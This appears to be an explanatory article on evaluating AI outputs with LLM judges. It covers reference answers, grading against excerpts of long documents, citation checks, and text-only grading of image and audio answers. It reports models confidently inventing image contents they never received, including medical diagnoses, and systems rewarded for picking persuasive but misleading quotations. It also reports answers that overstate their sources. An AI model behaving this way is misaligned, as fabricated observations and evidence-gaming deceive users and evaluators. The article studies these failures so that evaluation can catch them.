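A reference that contains only the final answer gives the judge no way to check the rest of the output. The SimpleQA prompt includes a sample answer that names Barack Obama's daughters and adds their birth dates, which aren't in the reference, and labels it correct. Under the same rules, an answer with the wrong dates would also be correct unless the judge happened to know the right ones. Likewise, the travel assistant could be graded correct for giving the right hotel limit even if it cited a section that doesn't exist.

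A reference that includes the reasoning can expose some errors that a grader would otherwise miss. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compared a grader that had a reference solution and a marking scheme with the same grader without them. The grader without them gave the higher score in over 60% of the comparisons, which the study attributes to that grader overestimating the proof. In the 20 cases where the two scores differed most, 80% of the proofs were well presented but had fundamental logical errors. Both graders could read the whole proof, so the one without the reference materials lacked skill, not access to the work. A worked solution can't help a grader confirm facts from a document that the solution doesn't mention.

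### Wrong references

Lee and colleagues tested how judges grade when the reference is deliberately wrong. They took questions from four datasets and replaced each correct reference with a false one. Some replacements were random answers of the same type, such as another person's name, and others were plausible mistakes. For each question they wrote one reply that agreed with the true reference and one that agreed with the false one. Thirteen judges then graded both replies against each reference. The researchers counted a verdict as correct if it followed the reference provided, even if that reference was false.

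Many judges did not follow the false reference. On a set of general-knowledge questions with random replacements, GPT-4o accepted only 27% of the replies that matched the false reference, and on science questions it accepted 14%. In one case the question was who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and both the reference and the reply gave the actor Bing Russell. The judge marked the reply incorrect because the answer should have been Shere Khan. An explicit instruction to use only the reference helped somewhat, reducing the drop in GPT-4o's accuracy on the general-knowledge questions from 37 points to 23.

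Lee and colleagues' results suggest that this isn't a fundamental limitation of LLM judges, although they call it one. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points in any of their tests. On the general-knowledge questions, the ordinary version of Qwen-3-30B lost 29 points, while the version trained to reason before answering lost 7. Such training doesn't always prevent large losses, since a smaller reasoning model still lost 40 points on the science questions. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step made it worse when the replacements were random.

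An obedient judge has the opposite problem, because it follows the reference even when the reference is wrong. Given a false reference from the random replacements, GPT-5 rejected the true answer to the general-knowledge questions 93% of the time. That is correct behaviour if the reference reflects a recent change or a private policy that the judge had no information about, but not if the reference is a mistake. A less obedient judge catches some mistaken references but also overrules some correct ones, and its user can't easily tell which is happening. In an example from *No Free Labels*, someone had swapped the definitions of annuities and individual retirement accounts in the reference. GPT-4o detected the swap and passed the correct answer, even though the study's prompts describe the reference as always correct.

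Judges are least likely to catch mistakes they would make themselves. When Lee and colleagues used the judge's own wrong answer as the false reference, the drop in accuracy almost vanished. References are therefore especially risky when the same model writes them and grades against them.

### One reference, two verdicts

Even with a good reference, the verdict depends on the grading prompt. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Noe, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had four systems explain the meaning of 30 British traffic signs, with parts of the signs covered to varying degrees. Two of the researchers had written a reference description of each sign. GPT-4o then graded all 4,680 answers under two prompts, once with a score from 0 to 10 based on accuracy, completeness and relevance to the reference, and once only on whether the answer was equivalent in meaning to the reference.

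In 373 cases (8.0%), an answer scored above 7 on the first prompt but failed the equivalence prompt. Only 28 answers passed the equivalence prompt but scored below 5 on the first. The 8.0% figure understates the disagreement because most answers scored poorly on both prompts. Of the 1,181 answers that scored above 7, almost a third failed the equivalence prompt. The failure rate among these answers was 22% when the whole sign was visible and 54% to 63% when at most three-tenths of it was, though few answers scored that high on heavily covered signs. Which system ranked first also depended on the prompt.

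In one disputed case, the reference answer was for drivers to slow down enough to be able to stop immediately, and the system's answer was for them to reduce speed and proceed with caution. An ordinary reader might consider these the same advice, but a lawyer might not.

The study doesn't establish which prompt is right. One of its authors graded 49 of the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the author's scores correlated at 0.81 with the 0-to-10 scores. The author agreed with the equivalence verdicts only 65% of the time, and the judge was stricter in every disagreement. But the author was told to accept any answer that identified the same sign, which is arguably a looser test than the judge's. The references also paraphrase the law, so matching them strictly is not the same as being legally accurate. GPT-4o powered all four systems and both judges, so the 8.0% may not be typical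 of other models or tasks.

### Choosing what to give the judge

A single reference suits questions with one acceptable answer, such as a date, a total or a name, provided someone keeps the reference up to date. Feng and colleagues' results suggest accepting matches without further checks and checking mismatches, or at least a sample of them, against the evidence. The judge should follow the reference in its verdict and separately report any reference that appears wrong, as the human annotators did in *No Free Labels*. Someone can then correct the references without guessing why a score changed.

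Using several reference answers makes sense when a task has a few distinct good solutions. *RefGrader* (2025) found that grading competition proofs with a multi-step procedure that used a set of candidate solutions was much more accurate than grading them in a single pass, though the extra steps may account for some of the gain. A longer list won't solve the problem when a task has countless good answers. Even for the short factual questions in Feng and colleagues' study, the lists of accepted answers missed many correct ones.

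When good answers vary but must share certain content, a list of requirements the judge can check from the output alone is usually better. If missing any item means failure, the list should leave out optional details. Such a list catches omissions well but does little to catch false additions. Adding "makes no unsupported claims" wouldn't help, because the judge would need the source to check it. For summaries, where any sentence may be false, Kumar and colleagues' results favour giving the judge the source without the reference.

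A team can test how its judge treats references by repeating Lee and colleagues' experiment on a small scale. It can give the judge false reference answers to a few dozen questions and count how often the verdicts change. A judge that still passes true answers that contradict the references is relying on its own knowledge, and its marks on private or recent facts deserve little trust.

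## Grading answers drawn from long documents

When a system answers from a book, a set of medical guidelines or dozens of web pages, the judge could in principle read the same material, but there is often too much of it, so developers provide a summary, a few quotations or an excerpt instead. People were grading AI outputs this way in 2021, and those early projects ran into many of the problems that LLM judges have now.

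### Rating book summaries without reading the books

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained models at OpenAI to summarise whole novels. They split each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised every passage, then groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and so on until a single summary covered the book. At each level, raters compared a summary only with the text the model had just summarised, which above the bottom level was itself a set of summaries. Wu and colleagues estimated that each piece of feedback would have cost over 50 times as much if it came from someone who had read the entire book.

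The ratings were quick to collect, but none involved comparing a summary with the book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter shows that the request is for a dance, but this isn't clear from the passage alone, and the model wrote that it was for "her hand in marriage". A rater who saw only the passage could easily accept this error. A rater one level up would then see a marriage proposal in the text being summarized and expect it in the new summary. The method can also lose a theme that builds up from small details, such as growing resentment, because each detail is too minor to include in a chapter summary.

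For their final evaluation, Wu and colleagues had two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rate the summaries. The model's summaries scored well below human-written ones on average. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single step, which Wu and colleagues attributed to errors accumulating from one level to the next. A team that grades from summaries can do a smaller version of this check by having someone read a few of the documents in full.

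### Quotations chosen by the system under test

A system can also choose the evidence that its judge sees. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a model to search the web, save extracts from the pages it found and write an answer from them. Raters used those extracts to judge whether the answer was accurate. It is much easier to check whether a text supports a claim than whether the claim is true, and raters agree with each other more when they check for support. But WebGPT sometimes relied on poor sources, and it told one questioner that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Nakano and colleagues also warn that this method rewards a model for picking references that raters will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole.

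Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) set stricter rules for quotation in GopherCite, a DeepMind system described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. Software forced every quotation to match its source word for word. Raters then decided whether the answer was plausible and whether the quotation was enough to show it was true. Menick and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict the raters' preferences and used its scores to train GopherCite. Like the raters, the reward model was given the quotation but not the rest of the document.

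Menick and colleagues showed raters correct answers from a public dataset with different quotations, and the verdicts depended heavily on the quotation. Raters accepted 83.5% of the answers when the quotation was a paragraph that a person had picked, 51.3% when it was the sentence closest in wording to the question and answer, and 3.5% when it was a random sentence from the same article. A rejection may therefore mean only that the quotation was badly chosen.

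Raters can also accept a false answer because it comes with a genuine quotation. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported. When raters compared the same answers with lists of correct and incorrect ones, they found only 22.2% truthful and informative. GopherCite answered "wings" when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, and quoted the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered that they burn them, and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

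A word-for-word match shows only that the words are in the source. The source may be unreliable, or the words may not be meant literally or may be retracted in the next paragraph. Menick and colleagues give the example of an answer that cites one study when several others have failed to replicate it. True answers can also be harder to support than false ones. Few web pages deny that an energy drink makes people grow wings, so a system that must quote a source has little to quote for the true answer. No short quotation could establish that no US president was ever an AI researcher. Both teams suggested having another model look for evidence against the claim, which is the idea behind debate.

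Today's models quote accurately but often quote too little. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had fourteen models answer 222 questions from four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, with a word-for-word quotation for every claim. An LLM judge saw only the question, the claim and its quotations. Claude Opus 5 gave a genuine quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but the judge found that the quotations fully supported only 37.1% and partly supported nearly all the rest. Zhang and colleagues then looked for better quotations in the guideline sections the model had read, and the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%. The model had therefore failed to quote full support that was in the source for almost half of its claims.

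On the original quotations, 75.6% of GPT-5.4's claims were fully supported, twice the share for Claude Opus 5. After the search, the gap narrowed to 92.7% for GPT-5.4 and 85.1% for Claude Opus 5. The results on the original quotations are more useful to a team that wants answers its readers can check at a glance, while the results after the search suit a team that wants to know whether the answers agree with the guidelines.

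### Whether a better judge can do without the document

Paying for a more capable judge is probably no substitute for supplying a long document. In the claim-checking test described earlier, Kumar and colleagues found that without the document, more expensive judges did almost no better than cheaper ones. On the RAGTruth answers, their most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.8, had an F1 of 0.217 without the retrieved passages, while the lowest-scoring judge that had them reached 0.336.

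For the same money, a team can give Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest of the judges, almost 17 times as much text as it could give Claude Opus 4.8. On tasks like these, a cheap judge that can see the document is therefore better value than an expensive one that can't.

Kumar and colleagues also built a judge from a small entailment model, which only estimates whether one text follows from another. Software combined these estimates into a network linking each claim to the evidence for or against it. Given the RAGTruth passages, this judge found 92.7% of the marked errors and raised 5.6 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with 91.5% and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When summaries paraphrased their source, the small model failed to separate good ones from faulty ones, flagging 92% of the good and 96% of the faulty. It may suit answers that stay close to their source's wording, but a team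 should test it on good paraphrases first.

### How much of the document to show, and in what form

Kumar and colleagues then varied what Gemini 2.5 Flash received with the RAGTruth answers. The first three rows of this table come from one test and the last three from another, in which the judge also saw the question and a list of what counted as an error. The two sets of rows are not comparable.

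| What the judge received | Recall | False alarms per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| No source | 0.607 | 12.4 |
| The source for a different question | 0.761 | 20.9 |
| The right source | 0.923 | 7.5 |
| The whole source | 0.927 | 3.36 |
| Only the three sentences nearest each claim | 0.908 | 3.73 |
| The whole source, with numbered sentences and a required citation for each complaint | 0.922 | 2.88 |

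Giving the judge the wrong source raised false alarms by 69%. It also raised recall, because the judge complained about more of each answer and some of the extra complaints happened to match real errors. If a software fault attached the wrong documents, a team that tracked only recall could believe its judge had improved. The false-alarm figures are also more reliable here than the recall figures, because they don't depend on matching complaints to marked errors.

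Irrelevant documents did much less harm when the right source was also included. Adding two, five or ten of them reduced recall by 2 to 5 points. If a team is unsure which of several documents an answer came from, it is probably safer to include them all than to guess.

When the judge saw only the three sentences nearest each claim, which made up 11% of the source, it kept 98% of its recall. False alarms rose by about a tenth, so the excerpt missed the target Kumar and colleagues had set in advance. When they gave the judge everything except those sentences, false alarms nearly tripled. This is encouraging for long documents, but RAGTruth's sources are mostly short, and finding the right three sentences in a 300-page report is much harder. The marked errors were also stretches of text in the answers, so the test is little evidence of how well a judge notices facts that an answer left out.

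Numbering the sentences and requiring a citation for each complaint reduced false alarms by about a seventh and lowered recall by only half a point. A judge can't cite a sentence to show that a detail appears nowhere in the source, so the instructions should also let the judge report that it found no support.

Asking the judge to restate the source before grading lowered its accuracy from 0.700 to 0.665 on a set of summaries of long documents, even though the restatements were mostly faithful. The judge did even worse when it restated its grading instructions instead, so the extra writing may itself cause some of the harm. The excerpt, citation and restatement results each come from a single run with one judge, so they are better treated as things to try than as rules.

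### When the whole document barely helps

On those summaries, giving the judge the full document raised its balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the judge couldn't make use of a source that long.

Some judges become less accurate as texts get longer. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested judges that read a long text and chose the better of two responses to it. Kev-4B, a small judge, was right 78.0% of the time on texts of about 4,000 tokens. Its accuracy was about 20 points lower at 8,000 tokens and fell to 44.4% at 64,000, though the longest group had only nine items. GPT-5.6 stayed at about 81% at every length. Two other judges refused most of the longest texts because those texts exceeded a 32,000-token limit. Both scored about 46% overall, which looks worse than guessing, but they were right 73.8% and 70.4% of the time on the items they accepted.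 A team should therefore count refusals separately from wrong verdicts.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* suggests finding the relevant passages before querying a small judge, but that may not be enough for summaries. When Kumar and colleagues selected evidence for the judge on the long-document summaries, its balanced accuracy fell from 0.692 to 0.680. Either the selection was poor or length was not the judge's only problem. A sentence in a summary may often combine points from several parts of a document, in which case a few selected sentences would not be enough to check it.

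### What an excerpt leaves out

Software that picks out the source sentences closest to each claim in an answer has no claim to search with when the answer leaves something out. Suppose the travel policy from the earlier examples limits Oslo hotels to $240 in section 4.2, and an appendix forty pages later lowers the limit for trainees. A trainee asks about Oslo, and the assistant answers "Up to $240, under section 4.2". An excerpt containing section 4.2 makes this answer look right. The answer doesn't mention trainees, so a search based on its wording might never reach the appendix. Searching with the question as well would help if the trainee had mentioned being a trainee.

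An excerpt also makes it hard to grade a reply that the document doesn't answer the question. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) pairs each question with two versions of a text that differ only in the key information. "I don't know" is the right reply to only one version. If the excerpt leaves out the key sentence, the judge can grade the reply no better than the blind judge in the second-floor case.

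Even an accurate extract can mislead when read out of context. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, studied deep research systems, which search the web and write long reports with citations. They checked whether each page still supported the extracts taken from it when those extracts were read alone. In two systems, 3.8% and 6.4% of the extracts failed because they had lost necessary context. Even at these low rates, a report that relies on 50 extracts could contain two or three such failures.

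*RCMN* (2026) points to a similar limit in work on misleading public messages. Models were given a claim and some context, but not the fuller evidence. They could often tell how readers would interpret a message and what its writer intended. They were much less reliable at identifying how it misled people, especially when that depended on missing information or a change of context. This partial view may be enough to choose which messages need a closer look.

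### Checking citations in AI research reports

Research reports combine most of these difficulties, because both the sources and the report are long. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) notes that most tests of judges use outputs under 500 tokens. Its own test uses outputs averaging over 9,000 tokens, for which a judge must also consider whether the sections agree with each other and whether the report covers its subject.

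A useful citation check has to compare each claim with the text of the cited page. Checking that the links work is easy but proves little. *MIRA* (2026) reproduces reports from its own research system and marks the claims that the cited pages don't fully support. Every link in those reports leads to the right page, but some claims don't appear on that page or appear only in part.

*CompareDR* (2026) gives its judge passages from the pages, not the short previews from search engines. The judge returns separate verdicts on the citation and on the fact. If the cited page doesn't support a claim but another page does, the citation fails and the fact can still pass. With a single verdict, a team couldn't tell a false claim from a true one with the wrong link. A page that wouldn't load counts as insufficient material, not as a contradiction.

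Claims often contain several facts, and a source may support only some of them. *Dr.Credit* (2026) has its judge split each claim into separate statements and give full marks only if the sources directly support all of them, including every important qualifier. One of its examples is a claim that a company launched in 2024 and raised $10 million. A source that gives only the launch date doesn't earn full marks, but two sources that each cover one fact can earn them together.

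Qualifiers need particular attention. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, told models to answer only from supplied material and found that most of the remaining errors overstated that material. For example, "many job sites prohibit bots" became a flat "no" to someone asking whether bots were allowed. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as judge, found unsupported additions in 2% of one model's answers to questions the material covered, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them in 17% of the same answers. Because the judges differed this much even though both could see the material, a team should include some subtly strengthened claims when it tests a judge.

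Some shortcuts weaken a citation check. *TVIR* (2026) compares charts with extracts from the cited sources and tells the judge to report only contradictions, not missing evidence. A judge following that rule would probably pass an invented number unless an extract contradicted it. To save money, *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) gives the judge a small model's summary of each cited page. If the summary omits a number, the judge may report insufficient evidence for a claim that the page supports.

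The systems under test use summaries too. Hirsch and colleagues compared each component's output with its input. Components that summarised one page at a time made mistakes in 0.9% of sampled sentences in one system and 14.9% in another. A component that summarised all the pages from a search made mistakes in 62.0%. This check has the same weakness as the book ratings, because it assumes that each component's input was correct, so they also traced errors in the final reports back through the earlier steps. In the AI-Q system, 84.7% of those errors began with the component that wrote the final report, and most of that component's errors were citation mistakes rather than invented information.

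Hirsch and colleagues' method agreed with people on 76% of 50 sentences, so it is better suited to finding weak components than to judging whether a particular sentence is wrong. Based on its results, they told the final writer to avoid uncited information and tried replacing other components' notes with the original extracts. These changes raised the share of claims supported by their citations by about 5 points without lowering the quality of the reports.

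### Choosing a view for one report

Suppose a model has written a short briefing on a public inquiry into a train crash. The inquiry's report is 300 pages long, or about 200,000 tokens. The briefing makes 60 factual claims and gives a quotation for each. The list below shows four of its faults.

| In the briefing | In the inquiry's report | What the judge needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| The signal failed at 6:42 | Page 31 gives the time as 6:24 | The sentence on page 31 |
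| The driver ignored a warning light | Page 58 says the driver did not react to the light, and page 59 adds that it was broken | The quotation and the next page |
| The inquiry did not criticise the maintenance firm | Page 212 criticises the firm | Page 212, or the whole report |
| Nothing about the brakes | The main recommendation is to replace the brakes | The recommendations, or the whole report |

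Quotations alone might expose only the wrong time, and only if the model quoted page 31, but they help the judge find the right pages. A program can check that each quotation is genuine, and the judge can then read it with the pages on either side. A separate search for each claim should add passages the model didn't choose. Together, these steps should be enough to grade most of the 60 claims, including the one about the driver.

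The other two faults require a wider search. To check a claim that something never happened or that the inquiry didn't say something, the judge can search the report chapter by chapter for a counterexample. To find omissions, someone should list the inquiry's main findings before reading the briefing, so that the briefing doesn't influence the list. The judge can then check the briefing against the list.

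For one briefing, the team can afford to try both the full report and the excerpts. At the prices Kumar and colleagues give, sending the whole report once costs 6 cents in input tokens with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $1 with Claude Opus 4.8. Sending it separately with each of the 60 claims costs $3.60 and $60, respectively. Sending 500 tokens of excerpts with each claim instead costs about 1 cent and 15 cents for all 60.

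The team can choose between giving the judge the full report and giving it excerpts by testing both on copies of the briefing with planted errors, such as changed dates and dropped qualifiers. The evidence for catching these errors should be spread across early, middle and late chapters of the report. The judge should also grade unaltered copies, to show how often it raises false alarms. If the judge does as well with the full report as with excerpts, the full report is better because it can't leave out a relevant page. If the judge misses more errors or raises more false alarms with the full report, the team should use excerpts for ordinary claims and keep the chapter-by-chapter search for the rest.

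## Grading answers about images, audio and video from text alone

When a judge reads only text, a team has to give it words in place of a photograph, usually a description of the photograph or a reference answer to the question about it. In 2023, the developers of LLaVA, an early open model that answers questions about images, used a text-only version of GPT-4 as the judge and gave it captions of each image and a list of the objects in it with their positions. Many judges can now read images directly, but some benchmarks still grade from text alone, at least one of them on principle.

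### One answer from question to verdict

That benchmark is Humanity's Sixth Sense, by Guo and colleagues. One of its questions, about a scene with musicians and their director, is whether the musician nearest the director's left could touch him without standing up. The reference answer is no, and an answer has to meet only one requirement. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the test, answered that the musician could not, because the director was too far away to reach from a seat.

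The judge received the question, the reference answer, the requirement and the reply. Its instructions were to treat the reference as correct, credit only what the reply stated, and ignore extra details unless they contradicted the requirement. The reply gave the same answer as the reference, "no", so it passed.

But this reply came from a run in which Guo and colleagues had removed the scene, so GPT-6 Astra made up the director's distance. A model that had received the scene could have given the same reply word for word, so the failure is hidden from any judge that reads only the text. Showing the judge the scene wouldn't help, because the reply describes it correctly. Only a record of what the model received, or a second attempt, would reveal the problem. GPT-6 Astra failed the same question on at least one of its two other attempts.

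### The case for hiding the picture from the judge

Guo and colleagues withhold the scene so that the judge does not interpret it for itself. This is a good reason when people have carefully checked the references and the judge is bad at the task, as Claude Opus 5 was.

Hiding the scene also makes the grading consistent. Guo and colleagues had judges from three companies grade the same answers from five models, and each pair of judges agreed on more than 95% of them. This shows that comparing an answer with these references is easy, but all three judges relied on the same references, so they could agree even if the references were wrong.

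The argument is weaker for long descriptions and medical reports, which can contain many true statements that no reference mentions. Even on short questions, the judge can't check the supporting details. Another question asked what had created a muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing, and what visible evidence pointed to that cause. Without seeing the scene, GPT-6 Astra guessed a flash flood or mudflow and listed exposed roots, uprooted trees and broken logs as evidence. The judge passed this answer too. The question had mentioned the mud and the rescue workers, and the invented evidence happened to fit.

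### An early test of descriptions

A description can stand in for the image when there is no reference answer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *MLLM-as-a-Judge*. They had models rate responses to questions about images on a scale of 1 to 5, then correlated those scores with ratings by six of the researchers. For GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model at the time, the correlation was 0.299 when it was given neither the image nor a description, 0.435 when it was given a detailed written description, and 0.490 when it was given the image. The last figure comes from the full collection of responses and the other two from a tenth of it, so it is unclear how much worse the description was than the image.

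In Chen and colleagues' scoring results, all three text-only models agreed less with people when they had the description. GPT-3.5's correlation, for example, fell from 0.223 to 0.154. The paper nevertheless says that text-only models judge much better with a description.

In a second task, the judges chose the better of two responses. Excluding ties, GPT-4V agreed with people 86.8% of the time with no image and 87.8% with the description. It could evidently predict most of these preferences from the responses alone, perhaps because one was clearer or more complete. This does not show that it could tell which response was true of the image. All these models are long out of date, but the no-image condition is still worth copying. Without it, a team could attribute the 87.8% agreement to its descriptions, even though they had barely affected it.

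### Answers about images that nobody supplied

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found that models often answer as GPT-6 Astra did about the director. They wrote 200 questions about images, on subjects from chest X-rays to licence plates, and sent them without the images to models from 2025, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models described visual details without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number on a Texas licence plate as "BYR 3342" and said there were exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle.

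Asadi and colleagues call such an answer a *mirage*. In an ordinary hallucination, a model adds false details to a real input, but in a mirage it invents the input as well. Telling models to base their statements on the visual evidence, a common instruction, made the problem worse, and most of them then produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time.

The invented images could be harmful. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, again with no image. Its answers were heavily biased towards disease, including heart attacks and melanoma. The prompt included a false statement that one image was attached, which probably made mirages more likely. But software that sends images to models often adds such a line, and it could remain in the prompt when an upload fails.

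Next, Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six established benchmarks, first with the images and then without them. Without the images, the models kept an average of 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with them, and the averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%.

These ratios include lucky guesses. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 medical questions with five options each, GPT-5.1 scored 43.9% without images and 65.5% with them, so it kept 67% of its accuracy. Subtracting the 20% that random guessing would score leaves 23.9 and 45.5 points, so GPT-5.1 kept about 52% of its accuracy above chance. That is still a poor result for a test meant to measure vision. Luck matters even more on VQA-RAD, another of the six benchmarks, where every question was yes-or-no.

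Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model, with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays. They left out the X-rays. On test questions it had not seen, the model beat all the frontier models and scored more than 10% higher than radiologists on average. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the benchmark's own.

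The small model had a large advantage because it was trained on questions from the same benchmark and could learn which kinds of answer tended to be correct. The result shows that many of ReXVQA's answers can be guessed from the text, but it doesn't show that the frontier models ignored the X-rays.

A judge with only the answer key can't tell how a model reached the correct option. The model could have used the X-ray, the frequency of common findings or patterns in how the questions were written, and its output can be identical in all three cases. Asking for an explanation doesn't help, because a model can describe an X-ray that would justify its answer. A judge with the X-ray could catch false details in that explanation, but it still couldn't tell whether the model had used the image.

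### Taking the image away from the model

A team can test whether a model needs an image by removing the image and asking the same questions again. When Guo and colleagues did this with GPT-6 Astra, its score fell from 53.6% to 6.6%. Without the images, the model passed only 4 of the 522 tasks on all three attempts, although it passed 67 at least once. These questions are therefore much harder to answer without the image than those Asadi and colleagues tested, partly because Guo and colleagues' questions require free-form answers.

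The 6.6% may be too low because the prompt for that run told the model to admit when it lacked information and not to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that prompt wording affects scores. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks they tried when they told it the image was missing and asked for its best guess than when they left the image out without saying so. They suggest that a model answering as if it had the image uses patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when told to guess. They didn't examine the model's internals to test this, and more cautious answering might also explain the drop. Either way, a team measuring how well a model can do without the image should remove the image and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged.

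The team then has to decide what to do with the questions a model can answer blind. Asadi and colleagues propose dropping every question that any of the compared models gets right without the image. This rule left 23% to 26% of the questions on three benchmarks. GPT-5.1's accuracy on one of them, a set of questions about microscope images, fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. But the rule also drops many questions that a model got right by luck. If three models guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on about 49% of the questions.

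Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, applied the same rule to 4,751 questions and measured the effect of luck. At least one of five models was right without the image on 61% of the multiple-choice questions, but random guessing would have reached 70%. On open-ended questions that weren't yes-or-no, where luck hardly helps, the figure was 17.5%. Seeing the image raised accuracy by 1 point on MedXpertQA-MM and by 77 points on questions about scanned documents. Results from another benchmark may not apply, so a team should run the test on its own questions.

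A model may have used an image even if it gives the same answer without it. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can tell from the output alone, and so uses a rough rule based on what the model does when the image is removed. If the model gives the same answer in similar words, the original answer is treated as suspect. If it admits that it can't see an image, the original answer is treated as grounded. If it invents a different answer, the case is ambiguous. Under this rule, an answer counts as suspect even when the model saw a common finding in an X-ray, if it would also have guessed that finding. The rule is therefore more useful for comparing models or sets of questions than for rejecting a single answer.

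### What a caption adds

A text-only judge can recognise a mirage fairly easily when there was no image, because any visual detail must be invented. This is harder when the model received the wrong image. Suppose someone asks about a fracture and the software attaches a photograph of a street sign. A model that replies "This is a street sign" has responded correctly, but a judge that isn't told what was attached may treat the sign as invented.

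Ahmed and colleagues tested judges on this kind of case. They paired each question with a black image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind. One judge read only the response and looked for an admission that the image was missing or some sign of doubt. Another also read the question and a short caption of the image the model had received. The researchers counted a mirage when the model answered as if the black or wrong image supported the question.

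People found a mirage rate of 39.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, before any extra training. The judge with captions reported 44.8%, and the judge with only the response reported 74.1%.

The human figure is an estimate based on people's labels for 420 responses from five versions of the model. The sample deliberately over-represents disagreements between the two judges. The researchers drew equal numbers of responses from four groups: those called mirages by both judges, by neither, by only the first, and by only the second. They then weighted each group by its actual share of all responses. The estimate's 95% interval is 33.4% to 46.1%, so the caption judge's figure for this model is consistent with the human one.

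The weighted results for all five versions together show how the judges differ. People called 25% of these responses mirages.

| Judge | What it read | Responses it called mirages | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | The response | 49% | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5.5 | The question, the response and captions | 39% | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o mini | The question, the response and captions | 29% | 0.78 | 0.92 |

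The first two judges are different models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the captions. But the third row shows the same model doing much better with captions than without. Its instructions also changed, so the captions may not account for all of the improvement, but a stronger model clearly wasn't required.

The judge that saw only the response made two kinds of mistake. It counted accurate descriptions of a wrong image as mirages, as in the street-sign example. It also missed plain statements that the image was unrelated to the question, because its instructions were written for missing images. The caption judge identified 190 responses to wrong images of the same kind in which the untrained model acknowledged the problem. The judge without captions classified 134 of them as mirages.

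The caption judge also reported too many mirages, mostly on wrong images. Some of these false positives had acknowledged the problem or described the image correctly, and others were gibberish. If gibberish counts as a mirage, the judge's agreement with people (kappa) rises from 0.63 to 0.84. Part of its apparent error is therefore a disagreement over what counts as a mirage, which a team could settle in the grading instructions.

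These errors can change which system looks better. One of the five versions was trained to match questions with images but not to decline when the image was wrong. The caption judge gave it a mirage rate of 69.7%, far worse than the 44.8% it gave the untrained model. Human labelers gave it 34.8%, slightly better than the 39.4% they gave the untrained model. Ahmed and colleagues state in their main text that the human labels preserve the ranking of the five versions, but in their appendix the order of three of them changes.

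Poor captions don't seem to be the cause. When Ahmed and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the images instead of captions, it returned the same verdict on 97.9% of 12,000 responses. The captions had at most twelve words and named only the kind of image and its main subject, but that was enough because the judge mainly had to decide whether the image showed the right subject. Agreement was lowest, at 95.5%, for wrong images of the same kind as the right one. Captions this brief would not be enough to check whether an X-ray shows a fracture. The test also compares GPT-5.5 with itself, so it doesn't establish that either set of verdicts is correct.

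Such a test should include questions with the right image, because a model that always declines will never produce a mirage. Ahmed and colleagues trained models to decline blank and wrong images, and mirage rates fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. In one training run, InternVL3-8B reached a mirage rate of 2.9% but failed to answer 44% of the questions that came with the right image. In a second run, the same model had a mirage rate of 13.5% and failed to answer only 6% of those questions.

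### Recordings and long videos

Captions are also a common substitute for sound. *AudioCapBench* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 models describe 1,000 recordings of music, speech and everyday sounds. The judge, GPT-4.1, had no access to the recordings. It compared each description with captions from existing datasets and scored it out of 10 for accuracy, completeness and the absence of invented content.

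Its instructions define invented content as anything the captions don't support, so the judge may penalise a real sound that a caption omits, like the dog's bark in the earlier example. Gemini 3 Pro scored 6.39 for completeness and 5.42 for avoiding inventions, while GPT-4o's audio model scored 5.12 and 6.30. Qiu and colleagues explain that more detailed descriptions carry a greater risk of fabrication. But they also contain more true details that a caption might omit, so a lower score for avoiding inventions could reflect either.

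A small model that mostly gave short, generic descriptions got the best score for avoiding inventions, 7.90, but scored only 1.63 for accuracy. A team that uses this kind of score should always read it alongside completeness. It should also take a sample of the details that the judge rejected and have people listen for them, to find out how many are really in the recordings. Having several independent captions for each recording would reduce the number of details wrongly rejected, since different listeners notice different sounds.

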